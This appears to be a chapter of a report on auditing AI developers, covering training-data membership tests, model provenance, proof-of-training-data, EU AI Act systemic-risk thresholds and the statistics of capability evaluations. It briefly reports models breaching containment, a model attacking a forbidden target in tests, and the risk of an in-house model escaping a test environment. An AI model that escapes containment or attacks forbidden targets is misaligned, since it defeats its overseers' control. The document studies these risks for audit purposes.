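An auditor also has to consider how likely it was that the developer used the document in the first place. Suppose a test catches 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members, and the auditor applies it to 10,000 documents, of which 10% were in the training data. It flags 50 of the 1,000 members and 90 of the 9,000 non-members. Only 50 of the 140 flagged documents, or about 36%, were really in the training data. In general:

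P(member | flagged) = (T × q) / (T × q + F × (1 − q))

T is the detection rate, F is the false positive rate, and q is the prior, the share of documents the auditor expects to be members before testing.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Prior | Chance that a flagged document is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 10% | 36% |
| 3.8% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 1% | 50% | 83% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 10% | 85% |

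The second row uses the detection rate that Banaei and colleagues measured with their near-perfect reference model. In the third row, the auditor already has good reason to be suspicious, perhaps because a former employee has described the dataset, so the same test is quite persuasive.

A negative result provides almost no evidence that a document was left out of the training data. The test in the first row leaves 9,860 documents unflagged, and 950 of them were in the training data. An unflagged document therefore has a 9.6% chance of being a member, compared with 10% before the test. An auditor can't use such a test to confirm a developer's claim that it left something out.

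### Pooling many documents

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection by combining weak signals from many documents. A newspaper that suspects a developer of copying its archive can use it without proving that any one article was used. If the signal from one document is a fifth as large as the random variation between documents, the average of 100 documents has a signal twice as large as the remaining variation. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on large language models only when the tester pools documents in this way.

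In the version by Maini and colleagues, a writer supplies published texts that the developer may have trained on and comparable texts that it can't have trained on, such as unpublished drafts. The tester splits each set in half. The tester calculates many membership scores, including Min-K%, for the first halves and fits a simple formula that gives more weight to the scores that best separate the two sets. The tester then applies the formula to the other halves and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large between the two sets if the developer had trained on none of the texts.

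Maini and colleagues tried this on each part of Pythia's training data. With 1,000 passages, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part. It was above 0.5 whenever they compared two sets of unseen text, so there were no false alarms. These are good results, but 0.1 is a lenient cut-off for an accusation because, even if all the assumptions hold, it allows a false alarm in one out of ten tests of innocent developers.

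Banaei and colleagues needed far fewer documents because they had matched pairs and a close reference model. With 13 pairs, they had an 80% chance of detecting the inserted documents at a 5% false positive rate. For the same result, they needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with a published checkpoint from before the stage. An auditor could plausibly get such a checkpoint from a cooperative developer, but not from a company that has published only a finished product.

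Most versions of dataset inference need grey-box access. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a method that needs only a model's output text, but the method can fail if the developer used less than half of the collection. In the method proposed in *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the tester fine-tunes the model on part of the collection and measures how much its answers change on the rest. The change tends to be larger for texts that were in the original training data. This method works only if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

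### The missing comparison

Both kinds of test depend on knowing the false positive rate, which may be impossible to measure for a commercial model. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why. To know how often the test would wrongly indicate that a developer used an article, the tester has to know what the article's score would have been if the model had not been trained on it. That would mean retraining the model without the article many times, on data that only the developer has.

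Testers therefore look for substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues criticize each one. Articles published after the model's cut-off date are certain to be unseen, but the model may predict them less well simply because they cover different events. Articles from just before and just after the date are more alike, but if the developer copied the newspaper's site a year earlier, none of them was in the training data and the test can't find anything.

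Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts can mislead a tester, even though the writer knows that the developer never had the drafts. A finished article usually differs from its drafts, and publishing it changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every extract from the Harry Potter books from its training data but kept Wikipedia pages, reviews and fan sites, the model would still assign a higher probability to the real text than to a version about Leo Osborne. A tester who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the books.

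If no suitable comparison texts exist, the tester can generate some with a language model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes this approach and treats distribution shift, meaning differences between the two sets of texts that are unrelated to training, as a main cause of failure in such tests. A cooperative developer that set aside a random part of its data before training can provide a better comparison set. The auditor would still have to trust or verify that the developer did not train on it.

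### Planted marker texts

A publisher who plans ahead can avoid the problem with a canary, a random string placed in a text before publication. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one by lot and hides it in the code of a web page, where a crawler will copy it but readers won't see it. Later, a tester measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the developer never trained on the page, the published string is no more likely to come near the top than any other. Zhang and colleagues show that the false positive rate then has a simple limit:

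false positive rate ≤ k / N

The tester ranks the N strings by the model's loss and accuses the developer only if the published string is among the k lowest. With 1,000 strings, the false positive rate is at most 1% if k is 10 and at most 0.1% if k is 1. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, because the newspaper randomly chose which string to publish. These limits depend on that choice being truly random and on nobody having quoted the string elsewhere.

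The limit applies only to false accusations. A string that the model saw once may leave no detectable trace, and a developer cleaning web pages may strip out hidden text, perhaps without knowing that the text contains a canary. Publishers can also use watermarks, which spread a random signal through the text by slightly favouring certain words. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers detected a watermark when as little as 5% of the training text carried it. Neither canaries nor watermarks help with the many texts that people published without a marker.

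### Memorised text

If a model reproduces a long passage almost word for word, that is stronger evidence that it trained on the passage than any of these scores. Researchers measure memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage and calculating the probability that it continues with the exact original text. They do this by multiplying the probabilities of each token. For a 50-token continuation, an average of 99% per token gives about a 61% chance of an exact copy, 90% gives about 0.5%, and 50% gives less than one in a trillion. Zhang and colleagues regard such copying as sound evidence if the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt doesn't already contain it, because a model would almost never produce it by chance.

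Copyright plaintiffs and AI companies have made sweeping, opposing claims about how much models memorise. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including the first Harry Potter book, which the researchers could recover almost verbatim.

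Commercial products are harder to study because developers change them often and repeated queries cost money. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tests four such products on 14 books. In most cases, the researchers extracted at least part of the first chapter nearly verbatim, but the output often diverged from the book after that. They call their results a loose lower bound on memorisation of those books and don't rank the products.

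An auditor can't treat the absence of memorised text as evidence that a developer didn't use a book. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest in Hayes and colleagues' test, 713 had been in the training data, but the researchers couldn't realistically extract any of them. Even for the easiest text, each attempt had about a one in 100,000 chance of success, so a tester would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting it. The models were small and had been trained on each text once, but the results show that a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

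Extraction also doesn't show where the developer got its copy. A famous paragraph may come from hundreds of websites that quote it. Extracting a whole book makes that explanation much less likely, but the developer could have bought the book, scanned it or downloaded a pirated file, and the model's output would look the same.

### Testing whether one model came from another

An auditor may also want to know whether a developer built its model from another company's weights or trained it on another model's outputs. Copied weights are easier to detect. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained from separate starting points shouldn't have closely matching parameters. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this fact in a statistical test that requires white-box access to the weights of both models. The researchers applied it to all 210 pairs of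 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked when one of the models had been fine-tuned on a large amount of text. A second version also works when the model's architecture has been changed, and it showed which parts of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) Meta had used to initialize Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters). This version doesn't give exact p-values, although in practice its results behaved like them.

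A developer can use the order of its training data to test whether a suspect model was copied from its own, even without the suspect model's weights. Models usually retain stronger traces of text from late in training than from early in training. A copy inherits this pattern, while an unrelated model would not be expected to show it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) develops tests based on this principle. The tests can require a great deal of text from the suspect model. They also require the original training data, so an outside auditor would need the original developer's help.

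Distillation is harder to detect, because the student may have its own design and starting point. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found it very difficult to identify a teacher from the student alone, but feasible when they also had an earlier model from the same developer. They measured how well each of the two models predicted the outputs of several possible teachers. If the newer model had improved much more at predicting one teacher than the others, that teacher was the likely source. They also note that many models already have a complicated ancestry, so it is hard to find clean examples for testing the method.

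Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained two groups of small models, one on a teacher's reasoning and the other only on reference answers, and compared each suspect model with both groups. They identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. The study was preliminary and used only one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, which they knew to look for. An auditor who already suspects a particular set of distillation questions could also check how confidently the model answers them. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that distilled models give more tokens a probability close to 1 when answering questions from their distillation data than when answering new ones.

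### Proof of training data

All of these tests try to infer what a developer did from the finished model. The evidence can be better if the developer prepares for a check before training begins. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose procedures called proof-of-training-data. These extend proof-of-learning, in which a checker re-runs part of the training, to check which data the developer used.

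The developer gives the checker its training data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints. The developer must also derive the random starting parameters and the data order from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing one character in the dataset would change the fingerprint and produce a completely different order. A developer therefore can't train on one dataset and later find another that fits the same checkpoints.

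The checker tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that the developer says came just before it. For a text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

If the held-out average is 3.2 and the loss on d is 2.9, memorisation is 0.3. In experiments, average memorisation was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on a batch of texts, and then faded. The checker can look for this jump at every checkpoint using only 1% of the data. This takes about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any training the checker repeats. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, that would still be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

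Choi and colleagues simulated several ways of cheating, mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

| What a dishonest developer does | What the checker can find |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another, to hide the data in between | A sudden jump in the parameters, and no trace of the earlier data after it |
| Invents checkpoints to smooth over that jump | The invented checkpoints show no jump in memorisation |
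| Claims data that it never used | Too few of the claimed texts show the expected jump |
| Adds undeclared data throughout training | Repeating a few random segments gives different parameters |
| Adds a little undeclared data in a few segments | Probably nothing |
| Makes small direct changes to the parameters | Probably nothing |

The method's main weakness is undeclared data. The checker can't measure memorisation of a text without knowing what it is, so only repeating the right segment of training would expose the addition. This is the most important form of cheating to catch when a developer claims to have trained "only on licensed and public data". Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model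 generates much of its own training material during training and the developer can't commit to it in advance.

As with proof-of-learning, confidentiality is an obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the parties could repeat the segments in a data centre they both trust. The developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a certain dataset produced the model without revealing either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. One zero-knowledge system takes up to a second per training update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one update of a 400-billion-parameter model could take 11 hours.

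A ledger of training steps requires much less computation but proves less. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that an auditor can confirm that nobody has altered such a ledger, but not that the developer carried out the training as recorded. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine a ledger with random checks. While the model trains, a separate program takes a compact fingerprint of the parameters and data at every update, signs it and links it to the previous one. The program also repeats randomly chosen updates to check that the declared data produced the recorded change. An undeclared update should then either break the chain or risk discovery if the program repeats that step.

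In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, keeping this record added at most 19% to the training time of the largest model. Someone with access to the training data and the model can use the record to check that a text was in the data, or that it wasn't, which neither membership inference nor the tests by Choi and colleagues could establish. The fast version assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. The record also identifies texts by their exact wording, so a developer could probably train on another model's paraphrase of a pirated book and still pass a check for the original.

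## What counts as a systemic capability

A systemic capability is one great enough to create systemic risk. The term is shorthand and doesn't appear in the EU AI Act. An auditor can check records of compute and training data without deciding what makes a model dangerous, but the result of a capability test means little until someone has decided how much ability is too much. The Act, a voluntary code and the developers' own rules each set that limit differently.

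### Capability, propensity, safeguard and risk

A capability is what a model can do when someone skilled tries to get the best performance from it. A propensity is what it tends to do, including things nobody asked for. One can increase while the other decreases. For example, Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but was far less likely to attack a forbidden target in OpenAI's tests. A safeguard is anything that stops a model or its users from doing harm, such as a trained refusal, a filter or a limit on who gets an account. Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so risk depends on attackers, victims and defences as well as on the model.

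The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), voluntary rules that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, lists capabilities and propensities separately. Its 14 capabilities range from offensive hacking to automating AI research, and its ten propensities include lawlessness, discriminatory bias and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. Another list covers "affordances" and other sources of risk, such as a model's tools, its number of users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

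Suppose two models are equally good at finding software vulnerabilities, and each gives an attacker a working exploit in 10% of attempts. One developer sells access only to vetted security firms, where a few dishonest employees make 20 attempts a year and filters stop 90% of them. The other publishes its model's weights, so attackers can remove the safeguards, and they make 5,000 attempts. A simple estimate of the yearly damage is:

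expected harm = attempts × share not blocked × success rate × average damage

If a successful attack does €100,000 of damage on average, the first model causes about €20,000 of harm a year and the second about €50 million, a 2,500-fold difference in risk between two models with the same capability. These figures are invented, and an average doesn't distinguish many small thefts from one attack on a power grid. The estimate also leaves out defenders, who could use either model to find and repair the flaws first.

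Anthropic lowered the risk from its model Claude Mythos without reducing the model's capability. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* says that people without formal security training reportedly used Mythos to find vulnerabilities and build working exploits. Anthropic limited access to vetted partners to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt, but anyone who stole the weights would have the model's full capability.

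### From definition to designation

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to these capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

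Under Article 51, a model can qualify in either of two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Or the Commission may decide that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. For such a decision, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
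- the quality or size of the training dataset;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results of benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
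- the number of registered end-users.

Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of these criteria, so there is no formula for combining them and a model does not have to score highly on all of them. For models that power AI agents, the European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* describes the panel as 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms and whose subjects include model classification. An alert prompts the Commission to consider the model but doesn't classify it. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November 2026, reports no qualified alert. The panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information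 from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment.

Under Article 52, a provider whose model qualifies the first way can argue when it notifies the Commission that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A company that spent 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a disappointing model could therefore submit test results showing how far it lags behind the leading models. Evidence of excellent filters probably wouldn't be enough. The burden is on the provider, and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk if the Commission finds the arguments too weak.

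The provider of a designated model must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk, so outsiders can see which models it has classified, though not necessarily on what evidence.

### A line that moves

Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, some model always qualifies. Even if every model were harmless, the most advanced would still have "high-impact capabilities". On a literal reading, a model could also lose those capabilities without changing, because newer models had overtaken it.

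The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the most advanced models at any time may pose new risks because they push the state of the art. In effect, the threshold for systemic capability is meant to change as models advance. A fixed list of known dangers would miss any that nobody had thought of. The possibility of new risks justifies watching the leading models closely, but it doesn't justify ignoring the ones just behind them. Designation partly covers those models, since it lets the Commission act on a model's impact even when its capabilities are no longer exceptional.

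### Four risks that don't depend on ranking

The Code of Practice also describes dangers in terms that don't depend on how a model compares with its rivals. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, providers must always assess four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
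- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

They must also look for other systemic risks.

For weapons and cyberattacks, the test under the Code is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do, so an assessor has to compare what attackers can do with and without the model. For example, a model that recites a chemistry textbook adds little for someone who owns the book. Loss of control depends much more on the model's propensities and how closely people supervise it. Manipulation may be the hardest to define, because advertisers and politicians already persuade large numbers of people. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*,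 a taskforce of companies that signed the Code has discussed how to identify harmful scenarios and considered combining the companies' forecasts of when models might reach more dangerous levels.

The four descriptions don't include a score at which a capability becomes unacceptable. Companies that sign the Code define their own "systemic risk tiers" in their safety frameworks and use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so they still have a good deal of freedom over where to set the limit.

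### The developers' own thresholds

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares these frameworks with the Code. It lists documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A framework typically names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and specifies the safeguards the company will have in place when a model reaches that threshold.

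In September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework defined that level partly as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help. Outsiders could check much of this by testing the exploits, and the makers of the affected software could confirm the flaws, since they need to know about them to repair them. An auditor would find it harder to decide how many systems count as "many", or whether restarting a stuck program counts as human help. An auditor also has less reason to doubt a developer that says its model is dangerous than one that says its model is safe, although a company may benefit from a reputation for building powerful systems.

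Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as past its CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage. A developer may treat a model as past a threshold as a precaution when it can't rule out the ability, so this treatment doesn't show that the model has it.

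An outsider could look for evidence on CB-1 by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills and comparing those who had the model's help with those who didn't, though such a study would be slow and expensive. The CB-2 claim is even harder to check, because it is a negative claim about weapons that may not exist yet, and no safe experiment could test it directly. An auditor would have to rely on tests of separate skills and on expert judgement, and could at least ask whether the experts disagreed.

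| Threshold | Evidence that a model has crossed it | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-impact capabilities | Performance that matches the most advanced models | Largely, for released models |
| EU designation | Equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII | Partly; the provider holds most user data |
| Code of Practice, CBRN and cyber risks | Significant help beyond what attackers already have | With difficulty; it requires a comparison without the model |
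| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Working exploits for many well-protected systems, made without human help | Yes, with access to the exploits and test logs |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Significant help for novices with known weapons | In part, through studies of harmless tasks |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Significant help with novel, more destructive weapons | Only indirectly |

### Three hard cases

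A mediocre model with 300 million users may harm more people than a highly capable one with 10,000. Suppose each user has one conversation a week, and one conversation in 100,000 contains advice that leads to serious harm. The popular model then harms 3,000 people a week, and the other harms about one person every ten weeks. The Act's definition seems to exclude the popular model, because a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities. But under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with reach as well as capability, and the Commission accepted in its 2024 explanation that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through reach. The Commission could therefore try to designate the model largely because of its user numbers, though the provider would have a reasonable argument against designation.

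*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. It gives bias as an example of a risk that becomes relevant when many people use a model, however advanced it is. The definition leaves out people who are affected without ever using the model, such as job applicants whose letters it ranks. It would be misleading to say that wide use gives a model a systemic capability, because the danger comes from the number of users.

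A second developer might have a model far stronger than anything on sale and use it only for its own research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Article 3's definition of a GPAI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading, the in-house model therefore doesn't raise the standard for "most advanced". Yet it could escape a test environment, or a thief could copy it, before it went on sale. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example framework from the evaluation organisation METR, avoids this gap by covering models that a company develops or uses as well as those it puts on the market. Outsiders may still be unable to check such a model, because only the company's staff know it exists.

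Many AI agents working together may also do what one can't. Some of the gain comes from repetition. If each agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a network and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 agents succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would probably be lower. Agents can also divide the work, with one mapping the network, another writing the exploit and a third testing it, even if none could carry out the whole attack alone.

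Signatories to the Code agree to test a model with tools and scaffolding (the software that lets it plan and act over many steps) that match its expected use. If customers will run the model in a team of agents, this should mean testing the whole team. But if the agents use models from three developers, each developer could truthfully report that its own model can't carry out an attack that the team can. The Act classifies models one at a time, so it isn't clear which provider, if any, would have to assess the combination.

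## Measuring capability, and when a score misleads

Once someone has decided how much capability is too much, assessors have to measure how much a model has. They can ask the model questions, set it long tasks, let it attack a simulated network or watch people work with its help. The more expensive tests usually resemble more closely the harm they are meant to predict, but they yield fewer results, so chance affects the score more.

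### Questions with known answers

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and the score is the share the model gets right. GPQA Diamond, the science test on which OpenAI's o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o 48%, has 198 questions. A simple program can grade multiple-choice answers. Evaluators often have another language model grade open-ended answers, using marking instructions written by experts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calibrates its automatic graders against human experts' scores, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

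One model may score higher than another because it is more able or because the choice of questions happened to suit it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes this problem as surprisingly understudied. The usual measure of the luck involved is the standard error:

standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

Here s is the score and n is the number of questions. For o1, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 83%. Its 29-point lead over GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance, though a 3-point lead on the same test could easily be.

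Benchmarks are quick and cheap to run, and they are most useful for comparing models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than one the developer has already judged safe, it probably needs no deeper testing. The method works less well for a model that outscores all its predecessors, because no model already judged safe scores higher.

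A high score doesn't show that a model can help with an attack. Someone who knows the theory of growing a virus may still contaminate the cultures. AISI advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone, and uses them partly to decide which models need slower, more expensive tests.

### Long tasks and the 50% time horizon

METR gives models software tasks that take human experts anywhere from seconds to many hours, and summarises the results in one figure, the 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in expert time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The model may finish much faster than the expert, and a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work unsupervised for 12 hours.

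METR first needs a length for each task, so it times experts. It uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts, as emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The model then tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written like this:

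P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes experts t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and s describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and s to the results. If h is 12 hours and s is 1, the model would succeed at 92% of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only three hours. An employer would care more about the 80% horizon, while a criminal who can retry after a failure might accept a success rate of 50% or much less.

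*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly measured horizons have grown. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, measured about 12. On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update puts the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, doubling every 3.6 months.

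The update also covers work that is harder to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics have long complained that METR's main tasks are too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR based its human completion times on a very small, biased sample of its peers, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. METR had already acknowledged much of the second point, noting that a program scores every task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Real projects often have changing goals and colleagues who disagree about whether the work is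 good.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates from internal data that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, less than a tenth of the work-week horizon reported for METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that the famous charts badly mislead readers about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

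I would be too quick, however, to treat one figure as real and the other as false. 

The two sets of tasks differ, and OpenAI estimated its own success rates. Those rates also rose quickly, from 13% in March to 35% in October on the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Results varied by type of work too. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

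An auditor worried about cyberattacks has less reason to discount METR's figures than an employer does. Developers have improved models most on tasks where a program can check the answer, and an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked. A long influence campaign offers no clear sign of success, so planning one is closer to the work that models still do badly.

### An attack on a simulated network

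Evaluators can also simulate the environment where harm would happen. AISI's cyber range is a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint later did so in 6 of 10.

A range tests whether an attacker can string many successes together, which separate exercises don't. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps would finish the whole attack only 3% of the time (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03). It would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish 30% of the time, and about 98% to finish 60% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore double the number of complete attacks. A model with no complete attacks may also be close to its first, so evaluators should report how far each attempt got.

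The newer checkpoint, with 6 successes in 10 attempts, may well be better than the older one, with 3 in 10, but these 20 attempts alone don't establish it. The exact 95% intervals for their success rates are about 26% to 88% for the newer checkpoint and 7% to 65% for the older one. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this wide would still turn up about 37% of the time.

The first result shows that Mythos Preview could complete the attack. Even if its true success rate were only 7%, someone who made 42 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But the interval accounts only for chance variation between attempts on one network. It doesn't account for differences between that network and a real company's, where staff might notice the intruder partway through the attack.

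### A trial with novices in a laboratory

For biological weapons, the most direct safe test is a human uplift trial, which compares how novices perform with and without a model's help. In a February 2026 study, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. They attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, or primary endpoint, was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks.

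Only 5.2% of the AI group (about 4 of 77 people) did so, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about 5 of 76). With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut the completion rate by four fifths or nearly tripled it.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the separate tasks, which gave them many more successes to analyze. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with AI help reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

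The trial is good evidence against the most alarming possibility, that the models would enable most novices to complete the work, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that might still matter for public safety. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate with reasonable confidence would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

A result this uncertain needs careful wording. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers report the average effect of being assigned AI help, with its uncertainty interval, rather than simply saying that AI "causes improvement". Random assignment supports a conclusion only about these participants, with these models, during the study. The models dated from mid-2025, so even a perfect trial would have provided little evidence about Astra.

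Such trials are generally slow. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running them. The solutions they recorded include standard task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure. These would make the next trial faster to set up, but people would still need weeks to learn laboratory work.

Fair comparison groups may also become hard to find. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected the work to go much faster with AI and didn't want to do it without AI. METR concluded that the true benefit was probably larger than its data showed and that the method was no longer reliable.

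A trial can also overstate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the trial's organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. The Forum suggests running these expensive studies periodically to learn about the general level of risk, instead of repeating them for every release.

### When every attempt fails

Developers often want to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the evidence is usually a run of failures. If a model fails n independent attempts, the highest success rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is:

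highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

So a model that fails ten times on a cyber range may still be able to succeed one time in four. (The figure is a one-sided limit. The upper end of the two-sided interval used for Mythos Preview would be about 31%.)

Under the formula, ten failures rule out only success rates at which an attacker with ten attempts would almost certainly succeed. To show that an attacker with 1,000 attempts is likely to fail, an evaluator would need far more than 1,000 failures. That many trials are practical for short questions, which a program can run overnight, but not for a long attack on a simulated network, let alone a laboratory trial.

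If a model fails a task in all 100 attempts, an auditor can say only that its success rate on that task, with the tools and budget used in the test, is probably below 3%.

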